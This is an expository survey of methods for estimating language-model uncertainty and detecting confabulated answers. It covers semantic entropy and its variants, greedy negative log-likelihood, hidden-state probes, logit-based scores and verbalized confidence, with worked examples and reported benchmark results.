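For the ten Zeus answers, whatever their wording, the groups contain 6, 3 and 1. If each group's probability is simply its share of the answers, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)=0.306+0.361+0.230\approx 0.898.$$

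The entropy is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It would be 0 for ten answers with the same meaning and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, for ten with different meanings. Unlike self-consistency, entropy also depends on how the minority answers are split. Six Olympias and four Corinths give an entropy of 0.67, while six Olympias and four different wrong cities give 1.23. Self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases.

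Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model's ten answers to a question fell into 1.9 groups on average when it was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the groups. The gap was wider on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied text, at 0.77 compared with 0.66.

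Sampling at a higher temperature made the answers more varied but less accurate, and AUROC was highest at a temperature of 0.5.

### With token probabilities and without

The original method takes $p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$ from the model's token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a discrete version because GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities at the time. This version replaces each group's probability with the share of samples in that group, as in the calculation above.

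The invented probabilities used earlier were 0.5 for Olympia, 0.3 for Corinth, and 0.1 each for Corfu and Athens. The ten sampled answers don't include Corfu, so the weighted version uses only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing these by their total of 0.9 and taking the entropy gives 0.937, compared with a true entropy of 1.17. Both versions underestimate the entropy because neither can include an answer that was never sampled. The weighted version is closer here because it doesn't depend on how often each answer occurred.

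Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues weight answers using the average log-probability per token instead of the total. They concede that this has little theoretical justification. In their experiments, the discrete version, which counts answers instead of weighting them, performed about as well as the weighted one, so a user who can't see the model's probabilities seems to lose little by using it.

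The 2023 and 2024 papers score identical answers on different scales. The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues (2023) print averages $-\log p$ over the groups, giving improbable groups the same weight as probable ones. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) weight each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. On the Paris figures, the first method gives 1.20 and the second gives 0.33.

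### The 2024 study in *Nature*

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They say the method doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

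They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and elementary arithmetic. Some datasets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

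For each question, a model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 graded it against the reference answer. The model then gave ten more answers at temperature 1, and GPT-3.5 grouped them by meaning. The entropy of the groups was the uncertainty score for the graded answer.

Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings. P(True), in which the model reads its own sampled answers and then judges whether a proposed answer is true, had 0.698, and a classifier trained on the hidden states had 0.687. The comparison with ordinary entropy is the most informative because the two methods use the same samples and differ mainly in whether they group answers by meaning. Even at 0.790, semantic entropy puts a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order about one time in five. Developers have long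 since replaced all six models, so these figures are not an estimate for a current system.

Grouping introduces its own errors. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

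### Answers that partly agree

A similarity score between 0 and 1 avoids the all-or-nothing decision about "1998". Lin and colleagues treat the sampled answers as points in a network, in which the strength of each link is the similarity of the two answers it joins. A helper model's estimate of the probability that one answer entails the other can serve as the similarity. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, set out several of the resulting measures. The plainest is the average dissimilarity between the answer under test, $\mathbf{y}_*$, and the $M$ samples:

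$$U_D(\mathbf{y}_*\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1-s(\mathbf{y}^{(i)},\mathbf{y}_*)\big).$$

If similarity is 1 within a Zeus group and 0 between groups, this gives 0.4 for Olympia, 0.7 for Corinth and 0.9 for Athens. Semantic entropy is 0.898 for all three.

Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of answers. Put them in a matrix $W$, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row totals, and compute the graph Laplacian

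$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate groups. For the ten Zeus answers, three eigenvalues are 0 and seven are 1. If two groups overlap in meaning, as "1998" and "1 October 1998" do in the BSkyB case, one of the zero eigenvalues becomes positive. Adding up how far the eigenvalues fall below 1 gives a group count that can be fractional, between one and two in the BSkyB case. A related measure, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues as coordinates for each answer and scores an answer by its distance from the average position of the samples.

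### Splitting a long answer into claims

A biography makes many claims, and two versions can agree on some and differ on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their career. The entropy would then be high even if the model could reliably state both facts correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning claims into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. A language model split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were wrong. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times in as few words as possible. The claim's score is the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers and the original claim, averaged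 over the six questions. When more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the researchers set that question's entropy to the maximum.

This method ranked true claims above false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat P(True) on AUROC, although P(True) was slightly more accurate once the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded. Most of the method's errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim. With about seven claims per biography, checking one paragraph takes some 130 extra answers.

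### What a few samples can miss

All these methods work from a handful of draws, and a handful can mislead. If a model gives one answer with probability $p$ and another the rest of the time, the chance that $n$ samples all agree is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n.$$

| How the model splits between two answers | Two samples agree | Five samples agree | Ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50/50** | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
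| **70/30** | 58% | 17% | 2.8% |
| **90/10** | 82% | 59% | 35% |

If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two samples will match more than half the time. In about one in six of those matches, both samples give the less common answer. Ten samples nearly always reveal a 70/30 split but miss a 90/10 split about a third of the time. Missing the split may not matter if the user has the common answer. If the user has the rare one, an entropy of zero is misleading, whereas a score that compares the user's answer with the samples would catch the mismatch.

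Small samples also make the entropy estimate too low on average, because they leave out rare answers. For the Zeus question, where the true entropy is 1.17, the discrete estimate averages about 0.83 with five answers and 1.00 with ten.

The score is also coarse. Five answers can split into only seven combinations of group sizes, which give only seven possible entropies, so many questions will tie. More samples help slowly, because the typical error in an answer's estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

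### Getting by with fewer samples

Discrete semantic entropy is zero for two matching answers and for ten, although ten are stronger evidence. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) accounts for this difference with a Bayesian method. The method starts with a prior, a spread of beliefs about how the model's probability might divide among meanings, and updates it with each answer. The score is the average entropy under the updated beliefs. With two possible meanings and a flat prior, the score starts at 0.50 and falls to 0.46 after two matching answers, 0.35 after five and 0.25 after ten.

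Token probabilities further narrow the possible ways to divide probability among meanings. If one string has probability 0.8, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.8, so the method can rule out any division that gives it less. The method also stops sampling once its estimate is precise enough, so it takes few samples for clear-cut questions and more for harder ones.

In tests on three open models and four datasets, this estimator needed 41% fewer generations on average than the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. Its advantage was largest with few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA with two answers per question, its AUROC was 0.737, against 0.670 for the discrete version. With five answers it was 0.763 against 0.734, and for a newer Mistral model on the same dataset the two scores were nearly equal.

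A black-box user can't expect the same saving, because the version that Ciosek and colleagues tested needs the probability of every sampled string, which they describe as key to the good results. It also uses 200 training questions per dataset to learn how many different meanings to expect. With text alone and a fixed number of samples, all questions with unanimous answers would still get the same score, as they do under the discrete version.

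Sampling also wastes computation when it produces the same answer more than once, and beam search avoids this. Fadeeva and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. When answers were two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step, so it ends with a set of distinct answers. The method then weights each answer by its probability. In the Zeus example, a search that keeps four candidates would return all four cities with their exact probabilities, and the entropy would be exactly 1.17.

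Fadeeva and colleagues prove that with ten candidates, beam search gives a smaller error than random sampling whenever the candidates cover more than about 84% of the model's total probability. Only 23% of the trivia questions met that condition, but the guarantee is for the worst case, and beam search helped more widely in practice. In the main comparison, with six small models and results averaged over six datasets, it improved every agreement measure they adapted, though sometimes only trivially. On TriviaQA it did well with three to five candidates. The benefit faded for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples repeat less often.

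Beam search requires access to token probabilities and control over how the software picks tokens. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that black-box users, who see only the text, could estimate the probabilities from samples, but they didn't test this. It would lose much of the benefit of avoiding repeated answers, because these users would have to count repeats to estimate the probabilities.

### Answer instability in four commercial models

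Arana and colleagues tested the plain counting approach on four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each model 50 school arithmetic problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a strict format, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. For each of the 520 pairs of prompt and model, they sampled five answers at a temperature of 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the final answers, which they call answer instability.

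All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 40 of them (9.5%). In the other 99 cases, the majority answer was wrong 61 times (62%). An application that withheld every answer with any disagreement would have avoided 61 of the 101 errors, but it would also have withheld 38 of the 419 right answers. Across all 520 cases, this yes-or-no rule has an AUROC of about 0.76. With the full entropy, the AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with wide margins of error. Arana and colleagues attribute the 40 unanimous errors to systematic misconceptions, but with only five samples per case, some may be cases where a sixth answer would have differed.

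Arana and colleagues report that answer instability performs as well as semantic entropy without needing a helper model to compare meanings. But their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match, which they acknowledge makes it functionally the same measure as answer instability. The experiment therefore can't show whether grouping answers by meaning helps.

The AUROC was also far higher on the formatting tasks (0.963) than on arithmetic (0.680) or multiple choice (0.656). On the formatting tasks, the "answer" that the program extracts is whether the output obeyed the instruction, which also determines whether the output is correct. Anyone who can run that check doesn't need to estimate the chance of failure. The arithmetic figure is based on only about 12 errors.

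Arana and colleagues also used disagreement to decide which questions to ask a model again, this time with an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, using 22% fewer tokens than asking every question again. Asking the same number of randomly chosen questions again helped much less, which suggests that disagreement helps identify the questions that benefit from a second attempt. They report 100% accuracy when every question was asked again, which is hard to believe because it would mean that step-by-step reasoning alone raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 60% to 100%.

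## Reading uncertainty from the probability of a single answer

Asking a model the same question ten times is an indirect way to estimate probabilities it has already computed. If the model gives "Corinth" a probability of 0.3, a user who can read token probabilities learns this from a single answer, while ten samples give only a rough estimate. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) therefore argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that the model's most probable answer is enough. Earlier researchers had used the probability of one answer as a baseline, usually without justifying it as a measure of uncertainty. The paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, derives this measure from the theory of scoring rules.

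### Two scoring rules and two kinds of uncertainty

A scoring rule such as the Brier score compares a forecast with what happened. Here the forecast is the model's distribution over complete answers, and a lower score is better. If the software draws answers from that same distribution, the average score shows how badly the model predicts its own output, which is one way to define uncertainty:

$$U(x)=\sum_{\mathbf{s}}p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)\,S(p,\mathbf{s}).$$

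The result depends on the rule $S$. The logarithmic score is $-\log p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)$, and its average is the entropy. Computing the entropy exactly requires the probability of every possible answer. The number of answers grows exponentially with length, and modern vocabularies have well over 100,000 tokens, so researchers have to estimate the entropy by sampling.

The zero-one score is 0 if the drawn answer is the model's most probable answer, $\mathbf{s}^*$, and 1 if it is any other. Its average is the chance of drawing another answer:

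$$U(x)=1-p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x).$$

(The zero-one score as Aichberger and colleagues print it would average to $p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x)\,(1-p(\mathbf{s}^*\mid x))$, but they state the result above.) For the Zeus question, the entropy is 1.17 and the zero-one uncertainty is 0.5.

Entropy and zero-one uncertainty can rank questions differently by risk. If the model gives Olympia a probability of 0.6, the entropy rises as the other 0.4 is split among more cities, but the zero-one uncertainty stays at 0.4. The split doesn't matter to a user who reads only the top answer, so the zero-one measure seems closer to what this user wants to know.

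The derivation doesn't establish that either measure predicts errors. The full derivation compares the model with every other model the training data could have produced, which adds a second term for what the model has failed to learn. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a model with billions of parameters. Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as most work on entropy does, and keep only the spread of the model's own answers. They acknowledge that a model trained on consistent but false data can give wrong answers with low uncertainty.

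### G-NLL

Finding $\mathbf{s}^*$ exactly would also mean searching all possible answers. Aichberger and colleagues use greedy decoding instead and call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{G-NLL}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(\max_{s_t}\,p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\Big).$$

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, and its G-NLL is −ln 0.684 = 0.380. The tokens contribute 0.105, 0.223 and 0.051, so the least certain token accounts for more than half of the score. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of answers, so it doesn't change the AUROC. G-NLL is 0 when the model is certain to give the answer, and it has no upper limit. For the Zeus question, the greedy answer is Olympia and the score is −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

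Unlike semantic entropy, G-NLL scores the specific answer the user sees, as long as the application shows the greedy answer. It loses this advantage if the application shows a sampled answer instead. For example, if the greedy answer is Olympia but the user sees Corinth, G-NLL is still computed from the probability of Olympia.

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the top answer's probability is easier to estimate than entropy. Generating the top answer once gives its exact probability, whereas an entropy estimate also depends on rare answers that a small sample will miss. They checked this with simulated distributions small enough to search in full. Greedy decoding found the most probable answer in every setting but one, while entropy estimates still varied considerably after several samples. The simulated vocabularies had at most 100 tokens and the answers at most four, so the result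 is only suggestive for real models.

### One answer against ten

In their main experiment, Aichberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba, which has a different internal design, with 7 billion. They used two versions of each model, one trained only to predict the next word and one that its developer had also trained to follow instructions. The questions were trivia from TriviaQA, elementary arithmetic problems from SVAMP, and real Google searches. The models answered every question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

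G-NLL used one greedy answer. The competing methods used ten answers, sampled at whichever of three temperatures worked best on held-out questions. These methods were ordinary entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without an adjustment for length, and discrete semantic entropy, which counts answers without using their probabilities.

| Method | Answers needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
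| **G-NLL** | 1 | 0.721 |
| **Discrete semantic entropy** | 10 | 0.707 |
| **Semantic entropy, adjusted for length** | 10 | 0.703 |
| **Semantic entropy** | 10 | 0.690 |
| **Entropy, adjusted for length** | 10 | 0.689 |
| **Entropy** | 10 | 0.677 |

G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. The improvement over discrete semantic entropy is small, but G-NLL needs only about a tenth of the computation to generate answers and no helper model. An application that kept the 80% of answers with the best scores would get 72.9% of them right with G-NLL and 72.0% with the best sampling method.

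The averages combine tasks with very different results. On short answers, G-NLL averaged 0.83 over the six models when a program graded by word overlap, and 0.72 when a language model graded instead. Grading by word overlap can make a probability score look better than it is, because extra words lower both an answer's overlap with the reference and its probability. Length can explain at most part of the drop, because discrete semantic entropy ignores length and also fell, from 0.81 to 0.71. On full sentences, G-NLL averaged 0.62 and discrete semantic entropy 0.61, too low for either to be much use as a filter.

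Three of the five cases in which another method outperformed G-NLL involved the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, where a sampling method did best under every condition. This was the largest instruction-tuned model tested, and so the closest to the commercial systems most people use. One model is too little evidence for a trend, but G-NLL's advantage may not carry over to larger models.

The choice of competing methods may also have helped G-NLL. All five sampling methods measure uncertainty about the question, while G-NLL measures confidence in the answer being graded. Lin and colleagues had already found that confidence better predicts whether a particular response is right. A more even comparison would have included a confidence score computed from the samples, such as the share of the ten that agree with the greedy answer.

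### When greedy decoding misses the most probable answer

Picking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. In a variant of the invented Zeus example, the first token is "Cor" with probability 0.5, "Olymp" with 0.4 or "Athens" with 0.1, and "Cor" continues as "inth" with probability 0.6 or "fu" with 0.4. Greedy decoding returns Corinth, which has a probability of 0.3, even though Olympia has a probability of 0.4. G-NLL is then 1.20, instead of the 0.92 that Olympia would give.

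This kind of error can only make the score too high, because no answer is more probable than the most probable one. It also matters little to a user who reads the greedy answer, Corinth, since 0.3 is the correct probability for that answer.

Aichberger and colleagues reply with an experiment on TriviaQA. They scored each question by the probability of one answer, obtained by random sampling, greedy decoding or beam search. The probability of the greedy answer was a much better score than the probability of an ordinary sampled answer. Beam search finds more probable answers than greedy decoding but takes more computation, and it improved the results only slightly.

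### Long answers and length normalization

Because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, they can look uncertain even when the model is sure of the facts. Length normalization, the usual correction, averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them:

$$\bar p(\mathbf{s}\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid s_{<t},x)\Big).$$

An invented example shows what this gains and loses. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

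| Answer | Token probabilities | Total probability | G-NLL | Length-normalized probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Corinth" (wrong)** | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| **"Zeus was the patron god of Corinth" (wrong)** | Six at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| **A right answer in 20 words** | All at 0.9 | 0.12 | 2.11 | 0.90 |

Without normalization, the right answer looks the least reliable of the three, because 20 small uncertainties about wording add up to more than one large uncertainty about a fact. Normalization corrects this, but it also lets six words that merely repeat the question raise the apparent confidence in Corinth from 0.30 to 0.83.

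In the experiments, G-NLL did better without normalization in all 18 combinations. The difference was about 0.01 on short answers. On full sentences, the normalized score averaged 0.55, barely better than guessing, against 0.62 without normalization. Aichberger and colleagues explain that most tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so averaging dilutes the few improbable ones that carry the information. If a model's longer sentences are also wrong more often, part of the advantage may come from the unnormalized score rising with length.

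In the same experiments, normalization improved both ordinary entropy and semantic entropy, so it isn't harmful in general. Developers therefore can't decide from theory whether to normalize and have to test both versions on answers of the length their application will produce.

### One meaning in several wordings

G-NLL scores the wording of an answer rather than its meaning. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the most probable wording has a probability of 0.5, so the G-NLL is 0.693. The Zeus question gets the same score, although the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Olympia only 0.5. Semantic entropy would easily distinguish the two questions.

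Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The zero-one score can be applied to meanings, which gives 1 minus the probability of the most probable meaning, or 0.1 in the Paris example. But finding that probability means collecting the different wordings, which again takes several samples. Self-consistency already estimates the same quantity by counting how many samples give each answer. Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether one answer can approximate it. For now, the practical remedy is to ask for answers in as few words as possible. Shorter answers leave less room for rewording, which probably explains part of G-NLL's better results on short phrases.

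Training after the next-word stage can also distort the probabilities. If it made them all more extreme in the same way, the ranking of answers might stay the same, but a distortion that varied from question to question would make the ranking less reliable. On full sentences, G-NLL's score fell from 0.649 to 0.562 between the untuned and tuned versions of Llama 70B and from 0.649 to 0.615 for the 8B model, while Falcon Mamba's barely changed. On short answers, some scores rose and others fell. These differences don't measure distortion alone, because the tuned models also give different answers and make different errors. Aichberger and colleagues offer no correction for the distortion and point to G-NLL's good average across both versions.

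### Semantic entropy probes

The model's hidden states may contain information about meaning that the probability of one string leaves out. In June 2024, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to read semantic entropy directly from these numbers. Their probe was a linear classifier:

$$P(\text{high entropy}\mid \mathbf{h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}},$$

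where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of hidden-state numbers at one layer and one token, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$.

To train the probe, the researchers had a model answer each question greedily and saved the hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They chose the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible. The probe learned to predict the label from the saved hidden state. This method takes ten samples per question during training but only one answer per question afterwards, and it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

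Kossen and colleagues tested five models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B, on four question-answering datasets. The probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 in the later layers. The top of that range deserves less weight because one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy, which means a probe can do well on BioASQ by recognizing the type of question.

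A second experiment suggests that the probes don't rely only on such shortcuts. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

To test how well their entropy probes predict errors, Kossen and colleagues also compared them with probes trained on whether answers were correct. The two did about equally well on questions from the datasets used in training. On an unfamiliar dataset, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11. This may be because a correctness probe learns which subjects in the training questions a model is good at, which doesn't carry over to other datasets.

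Kossen and colleagues found that the probes approached but did not match the error detection of full semantic entropy, which uses ten extra answers. The probes also share the limits of semantic entropy, which is a property of the question rather than of any one answer. Even a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of an answer has learned to predict how much other answers would vary, not whether that answer is right.

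More recent methods follow how the hidden states change during generation. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* that their method outperforms both output probabilities and repeated sampling. Another group's test, described next, gave mixed results.

### Part of an answer, or none

Kossen and colleagues found that a probe worked almost as well on the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything, so it may be possible to score an answer before it is finished. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) tested two ways of doing this.

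The first, Logit Magnitude, works directly on the logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, about 0.73 and 0.27. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already proposed using the information that softmax discards, in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*. Zhu and colleagues score each token by the size of its highest positive logits. They keep the $M$ largest token scores so far and stop when no new token has entered that group for a set number of steps. The uncertainty of the answer is the average of the $M$ scores.

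Oddly, larger logits raise the uncertainty score. Zhu and colleagues argue that tokens with large logits strongly influence the answer, but this doesn't explain why they should indicate an error. The sum may be large when several candidate tokens have high logits, though the case for the score is mainly empirical.

They tested it on questions about supplied conversational passages, news articles and medical records. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the partial score had an AUROC of 0.750 on the news questions after an average of 11.7 tokens, compared with 0.751 for the complete answer, which averaged 15.7 tokens. Semantic entropy was slightly better, at 0.761. On the medical records, the partial score reached 0.770 and semantic entropy only 0.667, even though semantic entropy used about 430 tokens per question and the partial score used 38. With another small model, Gemma4-4B, the hidden-state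 method from Bu and colleagues scored 0.696 on the news questions, compared with 0.612 for semantic entropy. On the medical records, the hidden-state method scored 0.373, which is worse than guessing.

Almost all of the saving comes from using one answer instead of ten. Stopping early reduced the number of tokens by only about 12% to 25% in the main tests, because the answers were already short. It also saves nothing when the score is good, since the user then wants the rest of the answer. The benefit should be greatest for long answers that an application can abandon halfway, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test those. They didn't include G-NLL either, so their results don't show which single-answer score is better. Their grading was lenient, accepting any answer whose word-overlap score with the reference exceeded 0.3.

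The score also failed in one case, with Llama 3 on the medical records, where it did worse than a simpler score based on probabilities. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had made the model's distributions too sharp. They saw no such failure in the newer models they tested, but they didn't study when it occurs.

The second method, MetaUE, predicts the Logit Magnitude score without generating an answer. A ready-made text encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts the score from them. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma. An application could use MetaUE to send hard questions to a stronger model before generating any answer. Because its only input is the question, it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

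### One sample, but not a black box

All of these methods work from a single answer, but they need more than its text. G-NLL needs the least, only the probability of each token in the answer. Aichberger and colleagues say that providers typically return these probabilities, whereas Wang and Zhang observe that many mainstream commercial models don't. The user must also be able to request greedy decoding, but the reasoning models that Rabanser and colleagues tested didn't let users choose the temperature.

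G-NLL is also harder to apply when the model reasons before answering. The probability of the complete sample would mostly reflect how the model happened to word its reasoning, while the probability of the final answer alone may be close to 1, because the reasoning has usually named the answer by then. The experiments above used answers of a phrase or a sentence, so they don't show how well G-NLL would work with either probability.

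Logit Magnitude needs the logits themselves, which a user can't recover from probabilities, and semantic entropy probes need hidden states. Once trained, MetaUE takes only the question as input, but it is trained on scores computed from a model's logits. A version trained on Gemma did almost as well on Qwen as one trained on Qwen, while transfer from Qwen to Gemma worked less well. Zhu and colleagues tested transfer only between these two small open models.

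A user who sees only a model's text can't use the methods that take less compute, because they need the model's probabilities. The user could estimate those probabilities by training an open model to imitate the closed one, or use a score that doesn't depend on them.

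## Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a black-box model is to ask for one in the prompt. The model then writes its confidence after the answer, for example "Corinth, 85%". This method, called verbalized confidence, needs one answer and adds only a few tokens to it, whereas semantic entropy usually takes ten extra answers.

A stated confidence refers to a claim rather than its exact wording, so a stated 90% for Paris should cover every wording of that answer. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) argues that a model can state a probability even when a question has several correct answers, and that any model that produces language can do so. In the paper's example, GPT-3 answers "What is 952 – 55?" with 897 and adds "61%" or "Medium". But the stated confidence is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it matches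 the chance of being right.

### Four ways to ask

The sample outputs below are invented, and in each of them the model prefers the wrong answer about Zeus.

| Form | Sample output | Confidence in Corinth |
|---|---|---|
| **One number** | Guess: Corinth. Probability: 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **Several candidates** | Corinth 0.70, Olympia 0.40 | 0.70 |
| **Full distribution** | Corinth 0.45, Olympia 0.30, Athens 0.10, none of the above 0.15 | 0.45 |
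| **Hedging words** | "Zeus was probably the patron god of Corinth." | About 0.7, after conversion |

A widely used prompt for the single number comes from *Just Ask for Calibration*, a 2023 paper by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues. The version in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which is almost unchanged, asks for the model's best guess, as short as possible, and the probability that the guess is correct. The drawback, according to *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), is that the model can focus on the answer it already prefers. Asking for several candidates makes it consider alternatives, but their probabilities can add up to more than 1, as they do in the table, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that this happens often.

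A model's verbal expression of confidence can be converted into a number in two ways. The prompt can offer a set of phrases with fixed ranges, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which uses ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Or the model can hedge in its own words, and a second model converts the hedge into a number. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) also tries a more technical form, asking the model for the parameters of a beta distribution, a curve that spreads belief over all the values between 0 and 1.

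Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared the first three forms in the table on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models, using three multiple-choice benchmarks and two with open answers. The full distribution had the lowest calibration error (ECE) and the highest AUROC for every model on both kinds of question. For GPT-4.1 on multiple choice, ECE was 0.263 with one number, 0.178 with two candidates and 0.136 with a distribution. AUROC was 0.648, 0.734 and 0.760, in the same order.

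On open questions, much of the benefit for a small model came from the "none of the above" option. Without it, the model has to divide all its probability among the answers it listed. Removing the option raised the ECE of Qwen3-4B from 0.33 to 0.50 and lowered its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.60, while GPT-4.1 lost much less. But *Hearsay or Fact?* notes that Qwen3-4B was worse calibrated with a distribution than with a single number on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems whose plausible answers are difficult to list in advance.

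### Early results in favour of asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* made the method popular. Its main result, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, was that in models trained on human feedback, the stated confidence was often better calibrated than the raw token probabilities. This gave users of closed models a reason to think they lost little by not having those probabilities.

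Later comparisons didn't all agree. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that found token probabilities better for less common questions. The 2023 result was also about calibration, not ranking.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, May 2025) is the broadest comparison so far. It compares 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded.

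Each model received one prompt per question. It asked for a short step-by-step explanation, the letter of the answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge in words if it was unsure. Tao and colleagues then computed three scores from the same response:

- the stated number;
- the length-normalized probability of the response;
- a rating of the hedging, from 0 to 1, by Llama 4 Maverick, which read the response after the researchers had removed the number.

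Averaged over all the models, hedging words had the best AUROC and the best ECE, in each case by roughly 10% over the next best method. The AUROC of individual models is more varied:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probabilities | Hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 3** | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.791 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.846 | 0.776 | Not available | 0.741 |
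| **Phi-4-reasoning** | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.601 |
| **Mistral 7B (v0.1)** | 0.263 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |

For several strong models, the number does as well as the hedging words or better. The hedging words have a large advantage in weak models such as Mistral 7B, but Tao and colleagues give a reason to discount this advantage. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any hedge, and the judge tended to rate such responses as highly uncertain. Many of them were wrong, so the judge was detecting poor responses more than measuring the uncertainty the model expressed.

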